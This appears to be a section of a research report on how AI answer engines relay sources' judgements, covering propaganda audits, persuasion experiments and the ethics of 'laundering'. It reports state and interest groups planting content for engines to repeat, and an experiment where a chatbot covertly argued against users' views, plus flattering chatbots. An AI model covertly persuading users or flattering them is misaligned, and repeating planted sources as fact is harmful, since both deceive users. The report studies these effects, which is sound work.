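NewsGuard's results have changed a good deal. In its August 2025 audit, reported by The Decoder, chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the chatbots gained live web search, and the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. In July 2026, NewsGuard worked with the American broadcaster NPR on 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), six chatbots debunked about three-quarters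 of them and failed less often than ordinary search results. The questions differed from year to year, so the improvement is hard to measure.

The AI summaries above search results did worse in NPR's test than either chatbots or links. Google's summaries debunked most of the falsehoods, but Bing's usually failed to. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context.

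### Does free access decide which sources engines use?

FDD says it got these results because many of the best newspapers charge readers or block AI crawlers, while state media are free. Leah Siskind of FDD argues in CyberScoop's *The quiet way AI normalizes foreign influence* that AI favours accessible sources, whether or not they are credible.

There is some evidence that when publishers block crawlers, the mix of remaining pages changes. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched a large collection of web text used for training models and picked out pages from state and public media. Among the English pages they picked out, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last sharp rise began in late 2024, when pages from independent public broadcasters fell several-fold, probably because publishers had opted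 out of crawling. However, these shares leave out private newspapers, and state and public media together made up only 0.19% of all English pages in the collection in 2025. The collection is also not the index that an answer engine searches.

If an engine retrieves state media, its answer can reflect the state's outlook. When Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media, the models' answers about territorial disputes shifted towards that country's claims. The shift was largest for English-language articles, which governments publish mainly for foreigners.

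Still, access can't be the whole explanation, because far more pages are free than any engine could cite. NPR found that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned outlets at mostly similar rates to ordinary search results. If blocked AI crawlers were the main cause, the rates would probably differ more, since newspapers that block them usually still want to appear in search. Some of FDD's examples do point the other way. Claude, for instance, cited Pravda for casualty figures in Ukraine, although Google's first 100 results for the same question didn't include it. Free access probably limits which pages an engine can cite, and the engine's search and the user's wording then largely determine which of those pages appear in the answer.

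FDD also noticed that answers were often milder than the pages they cited. ChatGPT wrote that Israel controlled more than 50% of Gaza and linked to an Al Jazeera article whose headline said that 70% had become "no-go zones". Few readers click such links, so most will see only the milder version, but FDD worries that those who do click will find the stronger one.

Governments can also influence a model through its training data. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) discusses a *Nature* article that examines this influence and focuses on China. An answer may give no link for a judgement the model learned this way. If none of the retrieved pages contains the judgement, an audit that compares the answer with its sources will class it as addition, even though a government wrote the original.

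### Which political publishers do engines rely on?

In *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026) studied how exposed political answers are to outsiders. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the policy positions of 13 parties in the United States and Japan. They then sorted the publishers of the sources for 3,861 answers by how hard it is for an outsider to publish there. Social platforms and self-run websites are the easiest, news media and companies are harder, and universities and governments are the hardest. The party's own website is a separate category.

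The engines differed widely in which sources they cited. GPT-5 took 67.2% of its American citations and 83.1% of its Japanese ones from the party's own site, and almost none from platforms or self-run sites. Platforms and self-run sites, where it is easy to publish, supplied 12.9% of Gemini's American citations and 17.2% of its Japanese ones. Claude relied more than the others on news media and companies, which made up 59.3% of its American citations. Telling the models that the user was progressive or conservative made almost no difference.

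Answers about ruling parties cited the party's own pages less than answers about opposition parties did. For questions about the Republicans, the party's own pages supplied 10.3% of GPT-5's citations and 0.9% of each of the other two models'. For the American opposition parties, the figures were 86.8% for GPT-5 and about 20% for the others. Mochizuki and Noguchi conclude that ruling parties are more exposed. But three of the four American opposition parties are small and newspapers seldom write about them, so the gap may reflect how well known a party is rather than whether it is in power. The gap was also smaller in Japan. The study measured which publishers the engines used, not whether anyone had exploited them.

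A party's own website is the safest source on this scale because outsiders can't easily alter it. But it may be the worst source for value judgements, since nobody has a stronger interest in describing the party favourably. GPT-5 is right to consult the website about the party's position, as long as the answer attributes any self-praise to the party. The researchers note that parties may present only their good side, but the study doesn't report how often the answers attributed such claims.

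### Placed on purpose or picked up by chance

Suppose the landlords' association in the invented rent dispute tells its members in a newsletter that the law "will leave fewer flats to let", and an engine happens to retrieve the newsletter. This is ordinary transfer. Now suppose the association puts the same sentence on a web page, hoping that engines will repeat it. The purpose is different, but the words in the prompt are the same, and the answer and the link below it may be too. Laundering doesn't depend on intent, so either both answers are laundering or neither is.

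An auditor usually can't tell from an answer whether a source's judgement got there by accident or was placed there deliberately. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as Dougan's speech or a software company putting itself at the top of its own list. Lawfare attributes some chatbot errors to accidental exposure to propaganda and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems. Many cases fall in between, since press officers have always written sentences in the hope that others will repeat them.

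However, a judgement that has been placed deliberately can be harder to trace. ISD found ChatGPT citing an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that a little-known Azerbaijani site had reposted, so a reader who checks the link sees the wrong publisher. In a later audit by NewsGuard, Copilot cited AmigoNews, an English-language site that looks like an ordinary newspaper but is part of a network of fake news sites that the Chinese government reportedly controls.

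## Do framed answers change what readers think?

Whether readers notice somebody's judgement in an answer is a separate question from whether it changes their own. A reader can think an answer is neutral and still ignore its verdict, or see the slant and still be persuaded by it.

### Do readers take the answers for neutral?

*Action, Ease & Personalization* (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Center for News, Technology and Innovation, draws on interviews with 53 people in the United States and India who followed the news and used a chatbot at least once a week. Some worried about bias, and one suspected that chatbots might promote products without disclosing a financial interest. Others thought chatbots were less biased than other sources. Many of the Indian interviewees saw them as neutral aggregators, and one called them "nothing but a library". An American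 interviewee said that chatbots "don't have an opinion".

Several American interviewees considered chatbots unbiased because they draw on news outlets with different points of view, but Lai and colleagues found that an answer can be slanted even when its sources are balanced. Only one of the 53 interviewees wondered how much of an answer came from each source.

Links also reassured people who didn't open them. Interviewees typically looked at the names of the cited sites and judged the answer by what they thought of those sites. One American saw no need to check answers because "you can always double check if you want to". If an answer repeats a trade body's opinion and links to the Reuters article that quoted it, a reader who trusts Reuters may end up trusting the trade body. Interviewees mostly checked an answer when the stakes were high or when it contradicted what they already thought,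 so they were least likely to check judgements they shared.

The interviews can't show how common these views are. Columbia Journalism Review describes a second interview study, with 20 participants, in which people also called AI platforms less biased than news publishers. Users seem less confident about accuracy. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, only 24% of Americans who get news from chatbots said it was easy to tell what was true, and about half at least sometimes saw news there that they thought was inaccurate. But people can doubt a chatbot's facts without thinking it takes sides.

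In experiments described in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average*, participants tended to view flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased, although the flattering ones made participants' attitudes more extreme. If people consider a chatbot unbiased partly because it agrees with them, an answer engine can seem neutral because it adopts the slant of the question. The early engines that Li and Sinnamon studied usually adopted that slant.

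Sometimes readers may be right to call a chatbot unbiased. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes a chatbot that researchers built to give voters non-partisan information before the 2024 American election. They tested it in an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas. Those who used it rated its information as trustworthy and unbiased. They also reported warmer feelings towards supporters of the opposing party, which one would not expect from covert propaganda.

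### The search engine manipulation effect

The best-known experiments on slanted search are older than answer engines. In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published experiments on what they called the search engine manipulation effect. They asked people which candidate they would vote for, let them use a mock search engine that ranked pages favouring one candidate first, and then asked again. They reported that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and by as much as 80% in some demographic groups.

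These figures are easy to misread, as Zweig explains in *Watching the watchers*, a critique published by the non-profit organisation AlgorithmWatch. Epstein and Robertson used a measure called vote manipulation power (VMP). If x people favoured the promoted candidate before searching and x′ favoured that candidate afterwards, then:

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

In the first experiment, one group of 34 people saw results that favoured candidate A, and A's supporters in that group rose from 8 to 22. Another group of 34 saw results that favoured candidate B, whose supporters rose from 23 to 24. Across both groups, supporters of the favoured candidate rose from 31 (x) to 46 (x′), so the VMP is 15/31, or 48%. Candidate A gained 14 of those 15 supporters. Zweig objects that anyone manipulating a real election would promote only one candidate, so it makes no sense to add the two effects. The participants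 were also Americans choosing between two Australian politicians they hardly knew, so almost anything they read might have changed their minds.

The most realistic experiment involved 2,150 people in India just before a real election with three candidates, and found a VMP of 10.6%. Zweig calculates that the promoted candidates gained between 2% and 4% of all participants. The 20% figure leaves out people who turned away from the promoted candidate. The 80% figure comes from one of many subgroups the researchers examined, so it could be high by chance. Zweig accepts that the effect exists and thinks it could matter in a close election.

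Epstein has since replicated the finding on other subjects. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024), 1,137 Americans without strong opinions searched for information on artificial intelligence, fracking or whether people are born gay. The equivalent of VMP was 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8%, respectively. The 25.0% for artificial intelligence means that, of the 246 people who saw biased results, the number who chose the promoted view rose from 124 to 155, an increase of only about 13 percentage points.

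An independent team, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), got a different result with a stricter design in *This Is Not What We Ordered*. They preregistered their experiment, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. They gave people with mild opinions ten search results, half for and half against, and changed only the order. The order made no difference to how people's attitudes changed. In earlier experiments, the first page of results had ranked one side higher and also included more results from that side. Draws and colleagues suspect that people adopt the majority view among the results they examine, though this part of their analysis was exploratory.

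If they are right, the main influence on readers' views is how much of each side people read. Readers have some control over that when they choose from a list of links, which they lose when an AI engine selects the material for its answer.

The slant of an AI answer might reach more people than the slant of a search ranking, because people can read the answer without clicking. In *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024), a ranking's bias helped predict changes of opinion only when people clicked through to the articles. But in one experiment in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, adding an answer box to biased results raised the VMP only from 44.1% to 48.7%, which was not statistically significant. People who saw the box opened fewer results, 3.35 on average instead of 4.25, so the box may have replaced some of the pages' influence.

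### One-sided summaries

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) report a more direct test in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. In April 2025, they showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary. The researchers had told GPT-4o to write it using only these results and to emphasise either the benefits or the harms.

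The summaries added no information, so this experiment isolates the effect of selection. In this report's terms, each summary transferred one side's framing and filtered out the other's. People who saw a summary of the benefits rated the product or practice 0.38 points more favourably on a six-point scale than people who saw no summary, and those who saw a summary of the harms rated it 0.40 points less favourably. Both shifts are about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves someone from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile after reading about benefits, or the 40th after reading about harms.

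Summaries of harms also changed people's intentions and their support for restrictions, while summaries of benefits had no significant effect on either. Placing the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle strengthened its effect on attitudes but not on intentions or support for policies.

Participants trusted the two kinds of summary about equally. But nobody saw a balanced summary, so the experiment can't show whether one-sidedness reduced trust. The page was also a static image of search results with no working links, and participants answered the questions immediately afterwards. Half of them finished the study in under five minutes.

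In a preregistered experiment reported in *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), people used AI-supported search to learn about ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates in order of preference. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive information for or against the system, in a neutral or highly flattering tone. The slant of the information strongly affected people's attitudes, and flattery had a smaller effect of its own. People who already knew something about ranked-choice voting were less susceptible to both.

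The two experiments gave different results on trust. Xu, Dash and colleagues found that summaries generally had more effect on people who trusted AI, whereas in the ranked-choice experiment, people with more prior trust in AI were less susceptible to slanted information. This may be because Xu, Dash and colleagues measured trust after people had seen the summary, and those it convinced may have reported more trust as a result. In the ranked-choice experiment, slanted information had more effect on people who held "machine heuristic" beliefs, roughly the idea that machines are more objective than people. These beliefs may predict who is at risk better than general trust does, since a person can rely on a tool for many things without thinking it impartial.

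Both experiments varied which side the information favoured, but neither varied whether judgements were attributed to their source, so they didn't test the effect of laundering. To test that, researchers would have to show some people "The tenants' union calls the law a long-overdue protection" and others "The law is a long-overdue protection", with everything else the same. The second sentence may well be more persuasive, but these results don't establish that.

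### Does noticing the slant help?

People can also absorb a view while writing. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, Cornell researchers gave about 2,500 people an autocomplete tool that favoured one side on issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions. Participants moved roughly half a point towards the tool's position on a five-point scale, even if they didn't accept its suggestions. Most found the suggestions reasonable and didn't notice the bias or the change in their views. Warning them about possible bias made no meaningful difference. Writing an argument takes more effort than reading one, so answer engines may have a weaker effect.

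In Epstein and Li's search experiment on artificial intelligence, 38.2% of those who saw biased results noticed the bias. But in one of the 2015 experiments, the few who noticed it changed their views more, on average, than those who didn't. Perhaps they thought there must be a good reason for the results to favour one side.

Knowing that AI wrote a text may not make it less persuasive either. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages were equally persuasive whether the label credited AI or a human expert, although most participants believed the label. Readers also can't tell from such a label that a judgement came from a campaign group.

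### Readers who bring their own slant

Outside the laboratory, people choose their own questions. Sharma, Liao and Xiao reported in 2024 that people asked more one-sided questions with conversational search than with ordinary search, and that a chatbot that shared their opinion made this worse. Asking one-sided questions is a form of selective exposure, people's tendency to seek information that supports their existing views.

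Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, found a related problem on Google, ChatGPT and Microsoft's AI-powered Bing. People tend to search in ways that reflect what they already believe, and the systems return results that closely match the query, which can reinforce those beliefs. Someone who suspects that rent control reduces the supply of housing may ask about that, and the engine will find pages that discuss it. The answer then strengthens their opinion instead of changing it. An experiment that measures only whether people switch sides would not detect this effect.

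People with strong opinions can also give up on a search. In *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024), opinionated participants who saw biased results interacted less with the page, and 19% abandoned the search. The researchers suggest a backfire effect, in which opposing material provokes resistance.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The strongest evidence against large effects comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot with web search and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two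 groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as the open conversation (0.36). Velez and colleagues also treated one of their questions as an imaginary vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month. Covert persuasion shifted that vote by about 1 percentage point, and the open conversation shifted it by 21. The 95% confidence interval for covert persuasion runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so its true effect on votes could be zero.

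The chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income, and after five weeks it had done so with only a third of the users in the covert group. The researchers then added a daily economics story and suggested topics of conversation for everyone, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered the subject. Even among users who received the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

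Covert persuasion also had a downside for the company behind the chatbot. Users in the covert persuasion group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they trusted it about as much as other users did.

In trials with 2,858 people, talking to a chatbot increased political knowledge as much as searching the web did (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, 2025). The benefit held across several issues, models and ways of prompting the chatbot. This is reassuring about facts but is weaker evidence about value judgements, because a voter can learn exactly what a rent law does and absorb a union's opinion of it in the same paragraph.

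### Why do the results differ?

The experiments exposed people to very different amounts of slanted text. The table includes a smaller test that Velez and colleagues ran during the first four weeks. They paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a favourable account and others a balanced one.

| Experiment | Slanted text | Shift in standard deviations | Time of measurement |
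|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, Dash and colleagues | One-sided summary of balanced search results | 0.25 to 0.27 | Immediately |
| Velez and colleagues, open | One conversation against the user's view | 0.36 | Immediately |
| Velez and colleagues, covert | Occasional remarks in conversations about other things | 0.034 | After eight weeks |
| Velez and colleagues, social media | Favourable account of a subject users were paid to discuss | 0.17, later 0.10 | After the discussion and three weeks later |

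The covert chatbot had to slip its argument into conversations about something else, where the sentences that mentioned basic income came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. An answer engine doesn't have this difficulty, because someone who asks whether a rent law is fair gets an answer entirely about the rent law. Of the tests in the table, the social media one is therefore probably the best guide to answer engines, because users were discussing the subject anyway and the comparison group got a balanced account. Its effect was about half that of the open conversation, but five times that of the covert remarks. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that biased sources could have a larger effect than the covert instruction they tested.

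Still, a framed answer can only influence people who ask the question. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections. About 0.51% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. In a British survey, by contrast, 13% of eligible voters said they had used a chatbot for political information in the week before the 2024 general election. These findings are compatible because a voter who asks one political question among hundreds of others counts in the survey but barely affects the share of conversations. None of these figures covers questions about dishwashers or medical treatments, which also invite value judgements.

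People seem harder to sway on subjects they know. Those who already knew about ranked-choice voting were harder to influence, and summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew less about the product. The Indian voters, who knew their candidates, moved much less than the Americans who were judging Australians. But familiarity can't explain the tiny effect of covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because it gets little political attention and many Americans have no firm view of it, and the single open conversation about it had a large effect.

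The role of prior opinion is less clear. Epstein and Li excluded people with strong views, and Draws and colleagues studied people with mild views, so their results may not apply to committed partisans. In the eight-week experiment, the covert effect was no smaller for people with stronger opinions, but it was so small for everyone that a difference would have been hard to detect.

*The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can cause increasingly large shifts in opinion. Velez and colleagues found no such build-up in their weekly surveys, and users whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities to influence them were no more persuaded. But the covert group averaged at most three conversations per person that mentioned basic income, so the experiment hardly tests the effect of a hundred. A build-up would also require a consistent slant.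 Answer engines often change their sources from one search to the next, so a user may read the landlords' view of a law in one answer and the union's in another.

Effects also fade, though not always quickly. About 60% of the effect in the social media test remained after three weeks. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days. In the covert group, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, nearly three times the overall figure, among users whose conversations had offered an opening for basic income within a day of the final survey. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data, so it is only suggestive. Most experiments measure opinions minutes after people read the text, but someone who reads about a rent law in March may not vote on it until November.

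## Can an answer be neutral, and is "laundering" a fair charge?

Calling an answer slanted suggests that the engine could have given a neutral one, and people disagree about whether it could. Some think an answer is neutral enough if it keeps to well-supported facts and balances opinions. Others think every summary reflects a standpoint, so an engine should at least show whose judgements it is passing on. A third group would prefer search engines to help people compare sources rather than answer for them.

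### Facts and balance

The first view is close to common sense, and engineers have often taken it as their goal. In 2021, Metzler and colleagues at Google proposed that language models should answer searches as an expert would. The problems they listed to solve included making the responses unbiased and fair to diverse perspectives, according to *Situating Search* (Shah and Bender, 2022), a critique of the proposal.

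An engine built on this view would answer a question about the invented rent law by saying that the law caps increases at 3% a year, then giving the union's and the landlords' opinions at similar length. A reader can prefer this answer to "The law is an attack on small owners" without believing that perfect neutrality is possible.

Somebody still has to choose the facts. The number of households the cap covers makes the law look like a protection, and the number of flats that owners have put up for sale makes it look like a mistake. An answer could give both, but it could also mention people still looking for their first flat, or the cost of enforcement. A 100-word answer has to leave something out, and the facts alone don't determine what.

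The question may also contain a judgement. In 2021, Google answered "What is the ugliest language in India?" with Kannada, which about 40 million people speak. Shah and Bender point out that answering such a question without challenging it accepts its premise. A balanced answer that listed several languages would still have accepted the premise and would have insulted more people.

Balance can also misrepresent a settled matter. *Understanding political bias and information transparency in the age of AI* (2026), a researcher's blog post, criticises studies that measure a model's bias by its distance from a political centre. It argues that treating equal representation as the ideal assumes all viewpoints start from the same reliable facts. Shah and Bender add that question-answering systems, like journalists, have a duty not to set fringe ideas beside well-supported ones merely because they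 conflict.

Defenders of balance can reply that it never meant giving every view equal time. Wikipedia, for example, gives each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, and usually leaves out the views of tiny minorities. This avoids treating the flat Earth as an equal side of a debate, but somebody still has to decide which sources are reliable, and Elon Musk disputes Wikipedia's choices.

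Proportion also works less well for values than for facts. If nine out of ten housing economists expected the cap to reduce the number of flats, an engine could fairly report this as the prevailing forecast. But counting economists can't show whether protecting current tenants is worth having fewer flats, because economists have no special authority on that question.

### Naming whose judgement it is

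The same blog post abandons the idea of a neutral centre and redefines neutrality as accurate information with transparent sources. Ozturkcan (2026), in *Zero-click AI epistemic injustice and the governance of digital knowledge infrastructures*, also holds that such systems are never neutral, but argues that the harm they do depends on their design. One remedy the paper proposes is attribution by default, where each answer would link to at least three sources and show their author, outlet and year.

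Links like these would help, but an engine could show all three and still write "The law is a long-overdue protection."

Wikipedia is stricter and forbids its editors to state opinions in the encyclopedia's own voice. They may not write that someone is the best baseball player, but they can name people who have said so or give a fact such as his batting average. The rule applies even to opinions that hardly anyone disputes. Editors should not write that genocide is evil, though they may report who has called it that.

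Other parts of the policy keep editors from overdoing this. They should state undisputed facts plainly, because "the newspaper believes the sky is blue" would suggest that somebody disagrees. They should name who holds an opinion instead of writing "many people think". Even the word "claims" needs care, because it can imply that the speaker is wrong. Editors may use biased sources, as long as they don't adopt the bias in the article.

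An editor who applied these rules to an answer about the rent law might make the following changes.

| Draft sentence | Problem | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "The law is a long-overdue protection." | Opinion stated as fact | "The tenants' union calls the law a long-overdue protection." |
| "The law will leave fewer flats to let." | One side's forecast stated as fact | "The landlords' association says the law will leave fewer flats to let." |
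| "Some people consider the law an attack on small owners." | Unnamed speaker | "The landlords' association calls the law an attack on small owners." |
| "According to the newspaper, the law caps rent increases at 3% a year." | Needless doubt about an undisputed fact | "The law caps rent increases at 3% a year." |
| "The law is a sensible compromise." | Opinion that none of the sources holds | None |

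Critics of attribution say it makes answers unreadable and casts doubt on things that are certain. The first complaint seems exaggerated, because naming the two organisations adds about ten words to the answer, and most sentences in most answers need no attribution.

The second complaint is harder to answer. Under Wikipedia's rule, editors attribute what is seriously contested and state the rest plainly, but someone has to decide which is which. If an engine writes "Health agencies say that vaccines save lives", it suggests doubt where there is very little. "Vaccines save lives" is better, but choosing it requires a judgement about the evidence that the rule doesn't supply. With the AI Overview on detransition, people disagreed about whether the rate was settled. So attribution reduces the influence of the writer's standpoint but doesn't remove it.

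Wikipedia's editors also argue about such decisions in public, sometimes for years. An answer engine makes them in seconds, often for a single reader, and the landlords' association may never see how the answer described it.

### Helping people compare sources

Shah and Bender think the mistake is having the system answer at all. They imagine someone facing eviction who asks, "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The relevant pages come from governments, religious and secular charities, and predatory organisations. A system that combines some of these pages into one answer keeps the user from learning what kinds of help exist or who offers them. Similarly, someone who asks for the best mattress may not yet know what they want from one, and people find that out by browsing.

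A list of links also shows who is making each claim. In the University of Washington's *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022), Bender describes a friend who waited on hold for an advice nurse, but the nurse couldn't help because the friend had the wrong medical plan. Bender says a page of links would have made the different plans easy to identify.

They also wouldn't be satisfied if the engine flagged a question as controversial and listed the views. They argue that knowing several views exist doesn't tell people how much support each has or what kinds of documents support it. By this standard, even the corrected answer about the rent law would fall short.

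Shah and Bender (2024) write in *Envisioning Information Access Systems* that when a language model reproduces biases, they are "stripped of their original context", where readers could more easily recognise them as somebody's ideas. One of their examples is from 2021, before AI Overviews. Google copied a University of Utah page's list of things to avoid when someone has had a seizure, but left out the words "Do not" that introduced it, so the dangerous actions looked like advice.

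They want search to keep some "friction", a small effort that gives people a chance to question a result or rethink what they asked. They accept some uses of language models, such as rewording a query to find more documents, which still leaves the user to read those documents. In Bender's *Risks of using "generative AI" for information access* (2024), the problem begins when a system stops connecting people with sources and generates "information" itself.

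The obvious objection is that people want answers, and some of the evidence is in Shah and Bender's own 2024 review. In one survey, 61% of more than 1,300 crowd workers couldn't imagine a search engine that sacrificed speed for quality. In a study of 89 adults, a third of those with low health literacy found a suitable clinical trial with the help of a conversational agent, while none did with an ordinary search engine alone. People weren't comparing many links before AI summaries, either. In Pew Research Center data, most visits to results pages without a summary led to no click on an ordinary result.

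In 2022, Shah and Bender replied that nobody had shown that users were asking for expert answers, and called the idea "a technologist's dream". This reply is much weaker now that so many people choose to use chatbots. The number who see AI Overviews is weaker evidence of demand, because users can't switch them off. Their claim that language models do no reasoning is also harder to defend now, but the argument about hidden sources doesn't depend on it.

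Ozturkcan replies differently, arguing that a preference isn't an informed choice if it formed when the design offered few alternatives. The need for speed or simple language may justify a shorter answer, but only if the system hides no more about its sources than it has to. The point about sources seems right, though it is risky to explain away what people say they want.

A better reply is that people can learn something from a list of results without clicking on any of them. Someone who sees the tenants' union and the landlords' association listed together knows there are two sides before reading either page. The clinical-trial result also comes from a task with fixed criteria, in which nobody had to decide whether a law was fair. The case for comparing sources is strongest for questions about what is best or fair. Shah and Bender largely accept that it is weak for simple lookups, such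 as the height of a mountain.

### Where the word "laundering" comes from

Klein developed a theory of information laundering in *Hate Speech in the Information Age* to explain how extremist movements gain respectability online. He treats hate speech as the illegitimate currency, which search engines, political blogs and social networks connect with more respectable material until it passes for accepted knowledge. They can do this "unwittingly", so the movement may be the only one that intends it. An answer engine that presents a union's opinion of a rent law as neutral does something similar, though the opinion is nothing like hate speech.

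Klein was writing about search engines that send people to other sites. Habgood-Coote argues in *Search Engines, White Ignorance, and the Social Epistemology of Technology* that search engines should be thought of as classifying information, not as sources of testimony. That view is harder to apply to an answer engine, which writes "The law is a long-overdue protection" in its own voice.

Agency laundering hides something else, the responsibility of whoever uses the system. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, say that a person or organisation launders its agency if it meets five conditions:

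1. It is morally responsible for some matter.
2. It ensures that another person, process or thing plays a causal part in that matter.
3. It credits that other party with qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. In doing so, it obscures the extent of its own part.
5. As a result, it fails to account adequately for events for which it is responsible.

In their example, the head of a university department wants to abolish phlogiston studies but fears the anger of the phlogistologists. The head appoints a committee of people known to want the same thing, then tells anyone who complains that the committee decided. The fifth condition separates this from honest delegation. If the head had expected the same result but appointed the committee out of a real commitment to democratic government, the head would have to explain only the appointment.

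Rubel and colleagues also discuss Facebook, whose advertising system let customers target users by antisemitic categories its algorithms had generated. Facebook's chief operating officer said the company had never intended or anticipated this use. Rubel and colleagues accept that she was telling the truth and still consider it a clear case of agency laundering.

The company behind an answer engine clearly meets the first two conditions, since it is responsible for its product and has a model write the answers. It meets the third if it presents those answers as neutral or reliable. Whether it meets the last two depends largely on what it says when something goes wrong. Google admitted a breach of its policies over the national IQ figures, which is at least a partial account, but it also partly blamed the web for lacking good material.

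The two kinds of laundering can therefore occur separately. An engine can present the union's judgement as neutral fact while the company that runs it takes full responsibility for the mistake. It can also attribute every judgement properly while the company blames the algorithm for the selection.

### Is the charge fair?

Walton (2026), in *The Captured Oracle*, makes the fullest case for a charge of this kind. In Walton's example, a voter asks an engine about a ballot measure and gets a reasonable verdict with citations, but an interested party wrote one of the sources to influence the answer. She acts on the verdict without knowing who shaped it. Walton thinks this wrongs her even if the verdict is accurate, just as a forged signature is still a forgery when the document's contents are true. The confident tone and the citations lead her to believe that somebody vouches for the verdict,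 though nobody has agreed to.

He calls this accountability laundering: the citations make it seem that someone has already answered for the verdict. Agency laundering, by contrast, hides the responsibility of someone who is actually responsible. To the objection that people also obey road signs and trust dictionaries without knowing who wrote them, he replies that a traffic engineer set the speed limit and an editorial board can defend the dictionary entry.

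Walton discloses that he runs a company selling services in this market. His main target is covert optimisation, so his argument fits the rent example less well. The union published its opinion openly and would gladly defend it. It is still responsible for the judgement, but readers of the answer can't easily see that the judgement is the union's. "Nobody answers for it" better describes a judgement that came from an anonymous AI-written guide or from the model's training.

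There is also a good argument against the charge: "laundering" sounds like an accusation of fraud, and few of the documented cases involve anyone who meant to disguise a judgement. Neither Klein's theory nor the Facebook example requires the company to intend the result, but someone who reads that Google launders propaganda will still think Google does it on purpose. It is fairer to apply the word to a sentence in an answer than to the company, unless the company knows about the problem and does nothing about it.

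Editors and encyclopedias were condensing other people's judgements long before answer engines did. A newspaper that copies the adjectives from a press release has laundered them in the same sense. The long history of this fault doesn't excuse it. Readers can write to a newspaper, and everyone who buys it sees the same article, so the people it criticises can object, but an AI answer may appear only once, to one person. A company could still choose to take responsibility for its engine as a publisher does, and Walton agrees that it is responsible for the engine's design and for the decision to publish verdicts at all.

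Companies can point out that they link to their sources. This defence is good when the link shows the union's name beside the sentence, but poor when the link is only a number that few readers will click.

Finally, an engine may choose better sources than its users would. Audits have produced conflicting results on whether AI Overviews cite more credible sites than ordinary results do. Even if they do, citing a good newspaper doesn't tell readers that an opinion came from a trade body the newspaper quoted. The defence is stronger as an argument about how much harm is done. Someone who gets a sensible verdict without learning whose it is may be better off than someone who believes the first angry forum post they find. Walton would say the first reader has still been wronged, though many people would probably settle for the sensible verdict.

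The charge of laundering is fair when an answer states a source's judgement as fact and gives readers no easy way to see whose judgement it is, but a slant in the answer is not enough on its own to justify the charge.

### Does it matter who said it?

A defender of answer engines might say that a good argument is good whoever makes it, so leaving out the speaker's name is neutral. Loi (2026) replies in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* that ignoring the source is itself a policy that needs justifying like any other.

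Loi thinks the policy is right for claims that people can check directly. A mathematical proof is valid whoever wrote it, and anyone can read the rent law to see whether the cap is 3%. But most of what AI systems read is testimony, which they can't check this way, so it matters who is speaking and what they stand to gain. If the landlords' association called the law fair, that would count for more than the same words from the union, because the association has strong reasons to oppose the law. Readers lose this information if the answer is only "The law is fair." Loi adds that an unexpected statement deserves extra weight only if the attribution is genuine and the speaker really lost something by making it.

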